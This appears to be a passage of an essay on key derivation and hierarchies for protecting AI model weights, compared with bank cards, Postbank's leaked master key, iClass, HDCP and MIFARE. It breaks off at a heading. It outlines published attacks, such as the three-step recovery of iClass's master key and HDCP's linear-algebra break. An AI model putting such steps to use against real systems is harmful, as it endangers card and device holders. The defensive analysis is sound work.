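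Banksys used a more efficient tree in which some keys have more descendants than others. Each key has a tag of ones and zeros, and the number of ones equals the number of steps from the first key, so the HSM reaches the key with tag 1011100010 in five steps. With 24-bit tags and space for only eight keys, a terminal can use 1,271,626 keys, which the HSM reaches in an average of 15.6 steps.

DUKPT (derived unique key per transaction), which Visa developed in the late 1980s, works in much the same way and is common in payment terminals. *Encryption and MAC'ing*, a developer guide from the payment processor Fiserv, describes deriving an initial key for each terminal from a base derivation key. The terminal derives a set of future keys and discards the initial key. It encrypts each transaction under a new key and sends a serial number, which the recipient uses to identify the base key and derive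 the other keys it needs.

The original DUKPT has a 21-bit counter and space for 21 future keys. It skips counter values with more than ten ones, which leaves about a million transactions and limits the recipient to ten steps from the terminal's initial key, with an average of about nine. Compared with the Banksys example, the terminal stores more keys and the HSM does less computation.

The two systems differ in how they make the key that encrypts a message. A Banksys terminal derives this message key from a stored key by another one-way step, so a thief who learns only the message key cannot compute any other key. The original DUKPT makes its PIN key by combining the stored key with a public constant by exclusive-or, so a thief who learns a PIN key can recover the stored key and compute any future keys derived from it. In either system, a thief who captures the whole terminal gets all its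 future keys, which work until the operator blocks the terminal.

Banksys also reversed the direction of a chain for Proton, its electronic purse. Customers paid in shops without a connection to the central system, so a shop's terminal might already have this period's key while a customer's card still had one from several periods ago. Daemen's solution is to choose the key for the last period first and compute the others backwards:

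K<sub>p</sub> = F(K<sub>p+1</sub>).

The company then releases the keys in calendar order. A terminal with the key for period 10 can apply F three times to get the key for period 7, but it cannot compute the key for period 11. Daemen's diagram starts the chain at period 1,024, which is enough keys for almost 20 years if each period is a week.

### A derivation scheme for model weights

The banks' chain can be adapted to weights by adding a level for each distinction that the model owner wants to make. The following scheme is an illustration, not a published standard:

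K<sub>version</sub> = F(root, "version" | v)

K<sub>customer</sub> = F(K<sub>version</sub>, "customer" | c)

K<sub>endpoint</sub> = F(K<sub>customer</sub>, "endpoint" | e)

K<sub>period</sub> = F(K<sub>endpoint</sub>, "period" | p)

The endpoint receives only K<sub>period</sub>, which serves as its key-encryption key for, say, one month. The other keys stay in HSMs. If the endpoint had K<sub>endpoint</sub>, it could compute the keys for all later months.

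| Field | What it isolates | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A key for version 4 cannot unwrap version 5's data key | Each version has its own data key |
| Customer | An HSM with one customer's branch cannot compute another customer's keys | That HSM has no key from a higher level |
| Endpoint | The owner can stop supplying one endpoint without changing the other 999 | The endpoint has not kept the data key |
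| Period | Last month's key cannot unwrap this month's copy of the data key | The endpoint deletes the data key when the month ends |

The conditions on the last two rows are hard to meet because an endpoint that has unwrapped the data key once no longer needs its key-encryption key. The fields keep the key-encryption keys separate but do not limit what a thief can do with a stolen data key.

The order of the fields determines which keys an HSM lower in the hierarchy can derive. In this scheme, a customer's branch covers only one version, so the owner must supply a new branch with each release. Putting the customer first would let the customer's HSM derive keys for all future versions. An owner who does not plan to delegate branches can use a single call, F(root, v | c | e | p), and keep only the root key in the HSM.

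The fields also need fixed lengths or clear separators. Otherwise customer 1 with endpoint 23 and customer 12 with endpoint 3 would both produce the string 123 and therefore the same key.

With 1,000 endpoints and monthly periods, one version needs 12,000 key-encryption keys a year. The owner stores none of them. The wrapped copies of the data key take up 480 kilobytes, and an ordinary processor can do the calculations in well under a second.

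The owner can choose between several ways of handling periods:

| Method | What a stolen period key gives access to | Contact with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each period | That period only | Every period |
| Reversed chain, as in Proton | That period and all earlier ones | Only when the endpoint needs a newer key |
| Forward chain or tree, as in payment terminals | That period and all later ones | None after the first key |

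Separate keys are best for endpoints that connect regularly. A reversed chain suits a customer who may keep using old versions after a subscription ends but has no right to new ones. Forward derivation is a poor way to control access because the endpoint can always compute its next key. It could still protect a retired version's data key if the endpoint has deleted that version's weights along with the old keys.

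Derivation also makes the command that rewraps the data key for a new endpoint less dangerous. The caller supplies only the endpoint's identifier, and the HSM computes the destination key internally, so an attacker cannot substitute a key they already know. The attacker might instead register a fake endpoint and wait for the service to deliver its key. Banks avoid this by loading keys into cards before issuing them. A model owner who has never seen the endpoint's hardware needs another way to check who is receiving the key.

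### Deriving the data key or the key-encryption key

The scheme above derives keys that encrypt the data key. An owner could instead derive each endpoint's data key directly and need no wrapped keys, but 1,000 endpoints would then require 1,000 different ciphertexts of the weights.

At the decryption speed that Zhu and colleagues measured for CryptoTensors, encrypting a petabyte would take about two days on one processor, and the work is easy to divide. Distribution is more of a problem. If each of the 50 customers has 20 endpoints at one site, and every endpoint has its own data key, the owner must send each site 20 terabytes instead of a single terabyte that the endpoints could share.

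If each endpoint has its own derived data key, a stolen key decrypts only that endpoint's file. This stops a thief who has one endpoint's key and another's file. But a thief who can extract an endpoint's key can probably also copy its file, and every file decrypts to the same weights, so the extra protection is small.

An owner can also derive one data key per version, F(root, "data" | v), and keep a single ciphertext. This makes the data key easy to recover, but the owner cannot destroy it without also destroying the root key. With a random data key, the owner can end all access to an old version by deleting every wrapped copy of the key, provided nobody has kept the unwrapped key. For most owners it makes sense to generate the data key at random and derive only the key-encryption keys.

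### Derived keys compared with random keys

The alternative to derivation is to generate a random key-encryption key for each endpoint, wrap it under the root key, and store it in a table.

| | Derived keys | Random keys in a table |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for 1,000 endpoints | The root key and a list of identifiers | The same, plus 40 kilobytes of wrapped keys |
| Use by an HSM at an offline site | Can compute keys for existing and new endpoints | Needs a current copy of the table and can serve only the endpoints in it |
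| Replacing one key | Add a generation number to the identifier and record it | Generate a new key and overwrite the old one |
| Recovery after a failure | Restore the root key and the identifiers | Restore the root key and a current copy of the table |

Offline use is a better reason to derive keys for weights than saving storage, which is irrelevant here. For example, if a customer runs endpoints on an isolated network with its own HSM, the owner can give that HSM the customer's branch of the key tree. The HSM can then derive keys for a replacement machine without contacting the owner.

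Derivation makes it awkward to replace a single key. The same inputs always give the same key, so the owner must change an input and record the change. Payment cards have a sequence number, which lets a bank give a new card a new key without changing the account number. A model owner would need a similar generation number for each endpoint and would have to keep a small table of these numbers accurate. If the owner restored an old backup of that table, the service could again issue a key that a thief already has.

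Derivation makes it easier to recover from losing keys, but this matters less for a model owner than for a bank. A bank that lost the random keys of a million cards would have to replace the cards. A model owner who lost the endpoints' keys could generate new ones and wrap the data key again, as long as the data key survived and the owner could still deliver the new keys securely.

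## How far a compromise spreads through a key hierarchy

Backups protect against losing a key but not against its theft. A stolen key may give access to other keys, and those to more, so the damage depends on how the owner has connected them. A directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, is a convenient way to trace these connections.

### The hierarchy as a graph

The graph has a point for each key and one for the weights. An arrow, or edge, runs from a to b if someone who has a can obtain b. The reach of a theft is the stolen items plus everything the thief can obtain by following edges from them.

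The example with 1,000 endpoints has 1,003 points: the root key, the endpoint keys, the data key and the weights. Edges lead from the root key to each endpoint key, from each endpoint key to the data key, and from the data key to the weights. A thief with the root key can reach every other point. A thief with a single endpoint's key can reach the data key and the weights, but not the root key or the other 999 endpoint keys, because the derivation function is one-way.

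Given the graph, a computer can work out the reach of any theft in a fraction of a second. Making the graph complete is harder, because it must include more than keys. An administrator's account that can edit the key service's policy needs an edge to the weights. The right to use the faulty command in IBM's 4758 needed an edge to every key the command could export. Backups and printouts also need edges.

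### Wrapping edges and derivation edges

A thief who steals a key-encryption key can recover a key it wraps only if they also have the wrapped copy. With a stolen root key, they can compute a derived key from just its identifier, which is usually public or easy to guess.

| | Wrapping | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief needs besides the upper key | The wrapped copy of the lower key | The identifier |
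| How the owner can remove the edge | Withhold or delete every wrapped copy before the thief gets one | Impossible |
| Keys created after the theft | Safe if the owner wraps them under a different key | Exposed if they come from the same root |

Suppose the owner has encrypted version 5 of the model but has not yet wrapped its random data key for any endpoint. A thief with the root key can already compute every endpoint key for version 5, but cannot use those keys to recover the data key. Once the owner sends out the first wrapped copy, a thief who obtains it can unwrap the data key and use it to decrypt the weights.

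The owner can also delete a retired endpoint's wrapped copy, which removes that edge for anyone who has not already saved the wrapped copy. A derived key has no wrapped copy to delete, so the owner can only stop using it and replace it with one derived from another root.

An owner could make a derivation edge removable by adding a secret random value to each identifier and storing those values separately from the root key. A thief would then need both the root key and the matching random value to derive a key. But the owner would have to keep a table of secrets, which derivation was supposed to make unnecessary.

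### The expected loss for cards

A simple formula helps a bank decide whether to rely on one root key. Let N be the number of cards and c the loss when a thief obtains one card's key. In a given year, the root key is stolen with probability p<sub>root</sub>, and any particular card's key is stolen by itself with probability p<sub>card</sub>. A stolen root key costs N·c, and the bank should expect N·p<sub>card</sub> separate card thefts, so

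expected loss ≈ N·c·(p<sub>root</sub> + p<sub>card</sub>).

The formula counts a card twice if the thief gets both its key and the root key, but this hardly matters when the probabilities are small. It also uses the same c in both cases.

With 10 million cards and a loss of $5 per card, N·c is $50 million. If the annual probability of losing the root key and the annual probability that a given card is stolen are both 1 in 10,000, each risk adds $5,000 a year to the expected loss, so the root key doubles a small loss. If the probability of losing the root key is instead 1 in 100, it adds $500,000 a year, 100 times as much as thefts of individual cards.

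A bank can avoid having a root key by keeping a table of random card keys, but thieves can steal the table too. Derivation therefore adds only N·c·(p<sub>root</sub> − p<sub>table</sub>) to the expected loss, which can be negative. The root key is the more attractive target because it also exposes future cards, but thieves have more opportunities to steal the table because the bank has to keep copying updates to every site.

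Using one root key is worthwhile if this added loss is smaller than the savings from not maintaining the table. That is plausible for a bank that keeps the key in a few HSMs and can block cards quickly and replace them affordably.

The chance that a root key leaks depends heavily on how many devices hold it. If each device independently has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the key, the chance that at least one does is 0.0004% for four HSMs and 9.5% for 100,000 card readers.

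The average also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A bank can absorb a few thousand dollars of fraud every year more easily than a single loss of $50 million, and c may rise if millions of cards need replacing at once.

### Postbank: employees took the key

Postbank, a state-owned bank in South Africa, pays social grants to millions of people. According to internal bank reports summarized in GroundUp's *Postbank security breach highlights SASSA's failures*, someone printed the bank's master key in readable form during a data center move in July 2018, and employees stole it. Sunday Times' *Postbank forced to replace 12-million bank cards after employees steal 'master key'* (2020) reports that the key was printed at the bank's old data center in Pretoria.

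Finextra reported that the bank counted about 25,000 fraudulent transactions worth $3.2 million and expected to pay $58 million, or less than $5 per card, to replace 12 million cards. The expected replacement cost was about 18 times the amount stolen.

The stolen key probably did not cause all of the fraud. GroundUp dates the transactions from March 2018 to December 2019, so they began four months before the printing. An official reply published by People's Assembly, a site that follows South Africa's parliament, confirms that the master keys were compromised but denies that any grant recipient lost grant money as a result. It blames poor handling of cards at post offices. The bank faced the replacement cost either way, because it could no longer trust the keys in any of the cards.

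Accounts of what the key could do also differ. Schneier (2020), in *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen*, calls it the master PIN key, but also repeats an internal report's statement that its holder could rewrite account balances. A bank can replace a key used only to check PINs on its own systems, although customers may need new PINs. Replacing a key used to derive the keys in card chips is harder, because every card contains a key derived from the old one.

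Replacing the cards took years. The South African Reserve Bank's *Variation of the conditions of the designation of South African Postbank* (2021) dates the discovery of "serious irregularities" to February 2019 and gives the central bank's deadline as March 31, 2021. Postbank missed that deadline, and the central bank then ordered new cards with new keys within 12 months, a deadline it later extended twice. Shortly before the extended deadline in March 2025, about a million old cards had still not been replaced, according to the South African Reserve Bank's *Fourth variation of the conditions of the designation* (2025).

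The delay came partly from a government freeze on hiring and on choosing suppliers, and partly from the cardholders. Damons (2025) reported in *New deadline for phase-out of SASSA Gold Cards* that Postbank's chief executive told parliament the bank had waited for customers to collect their new cards and that many had not come. The central bank let the old cards keep working because people needed them to get their money.

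Postbank finally set August 31, 2026 as the last day to switch cards without losing access to the September payment (SAnews, *SASSA gold card migration deadline today*, 2026). Three days before that deadline, and seven and a half years after the discovery, it had completed just over 80% of the planned replacements (SAnews, *1.8 million grant beneficiaries have migrated to black cards*, 2026).

The replacement cards also had problems, and in 2025 the central bank ordered Postbank to generate another key and issue a second type of new card. It also required an independent auditor to witness every key ceremony, the formal procedure for creating or loading a key. A new root key gives little protection if the people and procedures that leaked the old one stay the same.

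### iClass: one card's key led back to the root

HID Global has sold more than 300 million iClass contactless access cards since introducing them in 2002. Users have included Mexico City's airport and the US Navy base at Pearl Harbor. Garcia, de Koning Gans and Verdult found in *Wirelessly Lockpicking a Smart Card Reader* that all Standard iClass cards worldwide used the same master key for access control, and that every reader stored it.

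The reader computed a card's key as

K<sub>card</sub> = hash0(DES(K<sub>master</sub>, serial number)).

DES has a 56-bit key and had already been broken in practice in 1997. HID therefore added its own secret function, hash0, which was supposed to make it hard to work back from a card key to the output of DES. In *Exposing iClass Key Diversification*, Garcia and colleagues reconstructed the function and showed how to reverse it. Because hash0 maps several inputs to the same output, reversing it gives between four and five candidates on average, one of which is the correct DES output.

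The attack on the master key has three steps:

1. The attacker imitates a card with a chosen serial number and has a genuine reader replace a known card key with one derived from the secret master key. The reader sends the exclusive-or of the two keys, so the attacker can calculate the new one.
2. The attacker reverses hash0 to get the candidates for the output of DES.
3. The attacker tries all possible DES keys until one turns the serial number into one of the candidates, and checks the result against another card.

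The search takes a few days on a specialized machine. With a table computed in advance for one serial number, it takes minutes.

In the graph, this weakness adds an edge from every card key back to the root. Stealing any one card's key then exposes all the cards, so even a tiny p<sub>card</sub> makes p<sub>root</sub> large. With 300 million cards, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of having its key stolen, the chance of losing the root is 95%.

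In 2010, Meriac and Plötz demonstrated a way to read the master key from the memory of early readers, whose chips HID had configured incorrectly. An attacker using this method did not need a card key.

HID also sold a more expensive version called Elite, in which each customer could have a separate master key. A theft would then expose only one customer's system, but the keys were also much easier to steal. Elite's additional derivation step was so weak that Garcia and colleagues could recover a master key after 15 authentication attempts with a genuine reader and five seconds of computation on a laptop.

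### HDCP: forty device keys revealed the root

HDCP encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. A central authority uses a master secret to compute a private key for every device. Any player must be able to agree on a key with any screen without contacting the authority.

In the original version, each device A has a public list v<sub>A</sub> of 40 bits, of which 20 are ones, and a private list u<sub>A</sub> of 40 numbers. The master secret S is a 40-by-40 table of 56-bit numbers. The authority computes

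u<sub>A</sub> = S·v<sub>A</sub>,

which means that each number in the private list is the sum of 20 numbers from the table, keeping only the last 56 bits. Two devices exchange their public lists, and each combines its own private list with the other's public one:

K = u<sub>A</sub>·v<sub>B</sub> = u<sub>B</sub>·v<sub>A</sub>.

Very small chips can do this calculation, but it uses only addition, so a thief can calculate some device keys from others. In a small example with four-bit lists, devices A, B, C and D might have the public lists 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. A's and B's lists add up to 1111, as do C's and D's, so u<sub>A</sub> + u<sub>B</sub> = u<sub>C</sub> + u<sub>D</sub>. A thief with the private lists of A, B and C can then calculate D's by addition and subtraction.

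*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues) showed that the private lists from 40 suitable devices are enough to recover a working copy of the master secret. Each private list gives 40 equations, so 40 devices give 1,600 equations for the table's 1,600 unknown numbers, which a desktop computer can solve in seconds. A random set of 40 devices is suitable about 30% of the time, and a random set of 50 almost always contains a suitable 40. Since devices reveal their public lists to anyone, an attacker can check whether a set is suitable before breaking open any of the devices. An attacker could also have become a licensed manufacturer and bought 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

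HDCP had a revocation list, but someone with the master secret could produce new key pairs that were not on it. Crosby and colleagues also described a receiver that copies the public list of whichever player it is connected to. The player could block that receiver only by revoking itself.

The graph must represent this attack with an edge that starts from 40 keys together, because no single device key leads to the master secret. Unless a pseudorandom function rules out such combinations, a designer should work out what an attacker could reach with many stolen keys together, as well as with each key alone.

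The HDCP master secret appeared on a public website in 2010, and Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. In *The master key*, a 2024 talk at the hacker congress 38C3, the people who say they published the secret described how they derived it from public sources and cheap hardware.

In HDCP 2, each receiver has its own public-private key pair, and the licensing authority signs the public key, as Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) explains. If the receivers' private keys are random, someone who steals the authority's signing key can create fake receivers but cannot compute the private keys of real ones.

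### Changing keys after the root is stolen

The chip maker NXP sells MIFARE cards for public transport and building access. NXP's *System level security measures for MIFARE installations* (2020) warns operators about systems that cannot update the keys on cards already in use. If a thief obtains the master key of such a system, the operator is no better off than if every card had the same key.

NXP recommends a way to renew keys without replacing the cards:

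1. The operator generates a new master key and gives it to all terminals alongside the old one.
2. Some well-protected terminals also receive a separate master key, from which they derive the keys needed to update cards.
3. When a customer presents a card, an updating terminal reads the version number of its keys, writes new ones if they are old, and then carries out the transaction.
4. After a transition period, the terminals that do not update keys stop accepting the old ones. A customer whose card still has old keys must first take it to an updating terminal.

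Until the last step, a thief can use a device at terminals that do not update keys to imitate cards with any serial number. After that step, terminals will turn away customers with old keys until they have visited a terminal that updates keys. South Africa's central bank kept postponing a similar decision.

Renewal fails if the thief already has the update keys or can record and decrypt the update messages. Model weights have the same problem. An owner can compute 1,000 endpoint keys from a new root almost instantly, but if the owner sends them encrypted under the old endpoint keys, a thief with the old root can derive those old keys and read the new ones. The owner needs a way to deliver new keys that doesn't depend on the old ones, and should set it up before any theft.

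### Dividing the cards among several roots

A bank can limit the worst case by giving different groups of cards independent root keys. The table shows the effect for 12 million cards if each root has a 1% chance of theft and the thefts are independent.

| Number of roots | Cards exposed by one theft | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every root | Expected number of cards exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
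| 1 | 12 million | 1% | 1% | 120,000 |
| 4 | 3 million | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 120,000 |
| 12 | 1 million | 11.4% | 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> | 120,000 |

Using several roots doesn't change the expected number of exposed cards, because thefts become smaller but more frequent. It is therefore worthwhile only if one large loss is worse than many small ones with the same total. This was probably true for Postbank, which would have found it easier to replace one million cards than 12 million.

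The estimated probability of losing every root depends heavily on the assumption that thefts are independent. If the same administrators manage all 12 roots in the same HSM, one dishonest group could take them all, and the chance of losing every root might still be close to 1%. Independent roots need separate staff, backups and equipment, which account for most of the cost.

Root keys can also be divided by purpose. NXP gives the example of a transit system in which terminals on unattended platforms only subtract money from cards, while terminals in monitored buildings add it. If the two functions use different master keys, someone who breaks open a platform terminal gets a key that can only reduce a card's balance, so it is of little use to a thief.

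Key versions divide cards by when they were issued. If a bank introduces a new root every year and its cards expire after four years, a stolen root exposes about a quarter of the cards in use. The bank can destroy each root once the last card issued under it expires. It must also know which root each card uses. The bank identification number, which is part of the card number, can show this. The South African central bank required a new one for Postbank's second set of replacement cards.

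### Intermediate roots and field devices

An intermediate root is a key derived from the main root and used to derive the keys for one group of cards or endpoints. Everyday work needs only the intermediate roots, so the main root can stay offline except when the owner creates a new group. A thief who breaks into an online HSM gets the keys for only one group. Keeping the main root offline lowers its p<sub>root</sub> but doesn't reduce the damage if someone steals it.

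The owner can improve on this by generating the intermediate roots at random and wrapping them under the main root. A thief with the main root then also needs the wrapped copies to recover the intermediate roots. The owner can keep those copies in a different safe, or delete them if other backups exist.

The root should also stay out of devices in the field as far as possible. Where terminals must work offline and need a master key, NXP recommends a Secure Application Module (SAM), a small tamper-resistant chip that performs operations with the key but does not release it or the card keys derived from it. The operator can limit how many operations the module performs before it must contact the central system. Someone who steals a terminal may still use the module for a while, but would have to break the chip to use the key elsewhere.

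An HSM that a model owner places on a customer's isolated network is a field device in this sense, even in a locked data center. It should therefore hold only that customer's branch of the key hierarchy, not the root key.

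## Why bank cards and model copies fail differently

The case for giving every endpoint its own key rests on an argument that works well for bank cards:

1. Attackers will break into some of the endpoints.
2. If every endpoint has a different key, a break-in at one does not expose the others.
3. Separate keys therefore limit the loss to the endpoints that attackers have broken into.

Some plans for licensing AI models use similar logic. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) suggests using security hardware to tie licensed weights to one device, so that nobody can transfer them to another. According to *Tessera* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in small devices, manufacturers increasingly treat models as something to license per device or per use.

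The first premise is hard to dispute. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two break-ins from October 2026. In the first, attackers used internal credentials to reach some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In the second, they got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines.

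### One account or the whole model

The second premise is true of the keys, because a thief who has the key for endpoint 412 cannot compute the key for endpoint 413. But the conclusion is about losses, so the premise must also hold for what the keys protect. It does for bank cards, since cards 412 and 413 open different accounts, but endpoints 412 and 413 hold the same weights, so a thief who has stolen them from one has little to gain from the other.

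If c is the loss from one exposed card and V is what the owner loses when the weights leak, then

card loss = c × number of exposed cards

weights loss = V if at least one endpoint leaks, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose attackers break into ten endpoints out of 1,000. A bank with 1,000 cards would lose 1% of what it could lose, and the model owner would lose everything. (The second formula is a slight simplification. If an intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them to itself, a later thief who publishes them does further harm.)

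RAND warns that a thief can take the weights from an additional, less secure copy even if a system's security is otherwise comprehensive. Running a model for customers tends to create such copies. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that companies usually train models on purpose-built clusters but run them on rented chips and in shared data centers. The same weights stay in use for millions of requests, which gives thieves time to find a weak copy.

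*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with a developer's technical know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. Weights are easier to secure because they form a single digital object, but this also means a thief needs to find only one copy.

### What a bank can do after a theft

Banks have several ways to limit the damage from a stolen card key, and most of them have no equivalent for weights.

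| | Bank card | Copy of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What one key opens | One account | The weights that every endpoint holds |
| How the device uses its secret | The chip computes codes and keeps the key inside | The endpoint decrypts the weights and holds them in readable form |
| What the thief needs afterwards | The bank's approval for most transactions | Computing power |
| Limit on the loss | Spending limits, and refunds for the customer | None that the owner can set |
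| Replacement | A new card with a new key makes the old one useless | A new key has no effect on leaked weights |
| Discovery | False transactions appear in the accounts | The original stays in place, so there may be no sign |

The third row matters most because a thief with the weights never has to contact the owner again, whereas a thief with a card key must keep going back to the bank, which can refuse each time.

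Stealing access to a hosted model is much more like stealing a bank card than stealing a copy of the model is. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) describes "LLMJacking", in which criminals use or resell a company's access to language models. Investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and at some organizations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. The charges stop when the provider cancels the credentials.

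Leaked weights can't be cut off in this way. By 2024, this had already happened to one leading model, or arguably to two, which RAND described as "irreversibly leaked". It cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Discovery can also be slow. Fireworks noticed the misuse of its credentials on October 6 and initially reported detecting no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). About a month later, the company confirmed that the attackers had accessed incomplete model weights. A bank would normally have seen fraudulent payments by then.

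The second row of the table shows why a thief may not need a key. *Tessera* recovered all the weights of three small models from a Jetson AGX Xavier, one of NVIDIA's small computers, by reading them through /dev/mem, a standard Linux interface to physical memory. This did not require exploiting a software flaw. Nobody can read a card's key this way, because the payment terminal never receives it. A TEE would block this method, but the small devices that have one usually give it little memory. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) explains that most designs for these devices therefore run only part of the model inside the TEE. In one such design, Slalom, the protected part checks the calculations of an ordinary AI chip outside the TEE, but that chip still has access to the weights.

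### Who controls which part of the system

Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, explained the risks of smart cards by asking who controls each part. On an ordinary computer, one person usually controls the processor, the data, the keyboard and the screen. A smart card system divides this control among five or six parties, including:

- the cardholder, who carries the card
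- the data owner, who controls the data inside it
- the terminal owner, whose machine handles everything that goes in and out
- the card issuer, who controls the card's operating system and initial data
- the manufacturers of the card and its software

Each division, or "split", creates attacks that would otherwise be impossible. For example, a customer who carries an electronic cash card can profit from altering the data on it, which the bank owns. The customer would have no reason to attack a card that stored only their own data.

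Schneier and Shostack identify two essential features of attacks by the cardholder on the data owner. The card must protect its contents without outside help, and the attacker can study it on his own terms in a laboratory, destroying as many cards as he likes to learn how they work. Such attacks had been particularly effective against pay-TV cards, where the subscriber also has the terminal, a set-top box, at home.

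When a model runs in a customer's own data center, the roles are split in the same way: the model owner is the data owner, and the customer holds the device. The closest match in Schneier and Shostack's list is a payment card that a customer uses to shop online from their own PC, because the customer controls both the card and everything connected to it. But a customer who breaks into that card gets only that card's secrets.

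The split matters even if the customer is honest. Schneier and Shostack describe "transformative" attacks, in which an outsider takes over someone's role. A thief who steals a bank card lacks the cardholder's reasons to behave well, such as keeping the account open. Similarly, a contract that may deter a data center operator from copying weights does not deter a criminal who has taken over the operator's machines.

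Besides making each attack harder, Schneier and Shostack recommend merging roles and making each party's role more transparent.

Merging two roles removes the attacks that one party could make on the other. A developer who runs the model in its own data center is both model owner and operator, so attacks by the operator on the owner disappear unless an outsider or an employee takes over the operator's role. The customer sends prompts over a network and holds only an access credential, much like the phone card Schneier and Shostack describe, which stores just an account number while the phone company keeps the balance on its own computers. A developer could also merge the customer and the data owner, but only by giving the weights away.

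Mondex, an electronic cash system, made cheating easier to notice by giving customers devices that could check certain values on a card without relying on a merchant's terminal. Attestation gives a model owner a similar check on an endpoint, but it identifies only the chip and the code, so it cannot show whether someone has copied the weights.

Banks also rely on monitoring. To reduce the damage from a dishonest terminal, a card could limit payments to $1 per transaction and one transaction per minute. That would still allow a loss of $1,440 a day, and Schneier and Shostack consider the real protection against such terminals to be the central systems that monitor for suspicious behavior. A key service can also monitor for suspicious requests, but it can't detect an endpoint copying the weights after obtaining a key, because copying doesn't produce a transaction.

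Schneier and Shostack doubted that a card's own defenses were strong enough to rely on. Chip cards probably succeeded anyway because a bank can tolerate an occasional broken card. But a model owner who relies on the endpoints' defenses needs every endpoint to stay secure.

### The chance that the weights leak

A short formula shows how demanding this is. Let p<sub>root</sub> be the chance that a thief obtains the weights through the root key in a given year, and p<sub>endpoint</sub> the chance that a particular endpoint leaks the weights or a key that opens them. With N endpoints, the weights stay secret only if the root and every endpoint hold. If all these events are independent,

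P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>root</sub>)(1 − p<sub>endpoint</sub>)<sup>N</sup>.

The following table uses 1,000 endpoints and a p<sub>root</sub> of 0.1%. All the probabilities are illustrative, not measured.

| Chance that a given endpoint leaks | Chance that the weights leak | The same with no risk to the root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63.27% | 63.23% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.09% | 1.00% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.20% | 0.10% |
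| 1 in 10 million | 0.11% | 0.01% |

In the first row, a perfectly safe root key would hardly help. In the last row, it would remove about nine-tenths of the risk.

When the probabilities are small, the chance that at least one endpoint leaks is close to N·p<sub>endpoint</sub>. The two risks are therefore equal when

N·p<sub>endpoint</sub> = p<sub>root</sub>,

which happens in the third row. An owner with 1,000 endpoints reaches this crossover only if each endpoint is 1,000 times less likely to leak than the root key. That is implausible if the root key sits in a well-guarded HSM and the endpoints are busy servers in other companies' buildings. In most large deployments, the endpoints are probably the greater danger. The main exception is an owner whose key service is poorly protected, for example because one stolen administrator's password is enough to change its policy.

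A bank would expect to lose little at the same probabilities. With 1,000 cards and a 0.1% chance of theft for the root key and for each card, the card formula gives an expected loss of 0.2% of the total at stake. The model owner's expected loss is 63% of V, a share about 300 times as large.

In the first row's situation, reducing the number of endpoints helps far more than protecting the root key. Cutting endpoints from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of a leak from 63% to 9.6%, and cutting them to ten lowers it to 1.1%. RAND calls it critical, from SL2 upwards, to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. The calculation assumes that consolidation does not make each endpoint riskier. A few very large sites might attract more determined attackers, but they would also be easier to guard.

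With the same root key, an owner who must keep all 1,000 endpoints can hold the total risk at 1% a year only if each endpoint's annual chance of leaking is at most about 1 in 110,000.

### Flaws that many endpoints share

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because endpoints often run the same software. In 2024 Oligo Security found a dangerous flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running and building on its models. Llama Stack decoded network messages with pickle, a Python format that can run an attacker's code when a program opens it. Oligo then found the same flaw in other systems for running models, including vLLM, SGLang and software from NVIDIA and Microsoft. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News (2025) traces the shared flaw to Meta's framework. The users of SGLang alone include xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud,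 according to Expert Insights' *Several Top AI Frameworks Hit By Copy-and-Paste Vulnerability*.

Individual products have had serious flaws as well. One flaw in vLLM affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 (Action1's *CVE-2026-22778*) and could let an attacker take over a server by using a malicious image. Another affected every version before 0.22.0, but only on servers running Python in its optimized mode, and the attacker had to publish a malicious model (NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026)). The second flaw would matter less for an endpoint that loads only the owner's signed model.

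RAND points out that flaws in widely used software take many resources to find but few to reuse, although each use risks revealing them. A thief needs to use such a flaw only once to steal the weights, and can target the endpoint that is slowest to install updates. If 990 of 1,000 endpoints install a fix on the first day, the other ten remain vulnerable, and each holds the whole model.

For a fixed p<sub>endpoint</sub>, the formula overstates the risk when endpoints tend to fail together. Suppose each endpoint still has a 0.1% chance of leaking, but they all share the same flaw and either leak together or not at all. The chance that at least one leaks is then only 0.1%. Including the root key's risk brings the total to 0.2%, compared with 63% for independent endpoints.

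The danger is that an owner will count only the separate risks of each endpoint and forget the common one. If s is the chance that someone uses a shared flaw to steal the weights, and p<sub>endpoint</sub> covers only the remaining risks, then

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>root</sub>)(1 − s)(1 − p<sub>endpoint</sub>)<sup>N</sup>.

With the last row's figures and an s of 1%, the chance of a leak rises from 0.11% to 1.1%. The shared software is in effect a second root, ten times as likely to fail as the first. Using different keys does not reduce this added risk, and neither does closing half of the endpoints.

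Variety also helps banks but usually hurts model owners. A bank that uses two kinds of chip, each in half of its cards, halves the damage if one turns out to be faulty. A model owner who protects copies of the same weights with two kinds of software gives a thief two chances to steal them. If each kind has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the risk of losing the weights rises from 1% to almost 2%. Model owners are usually safer running one carefully reviewed system everywhere and updating it quickly.

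### What separate keys still achieve

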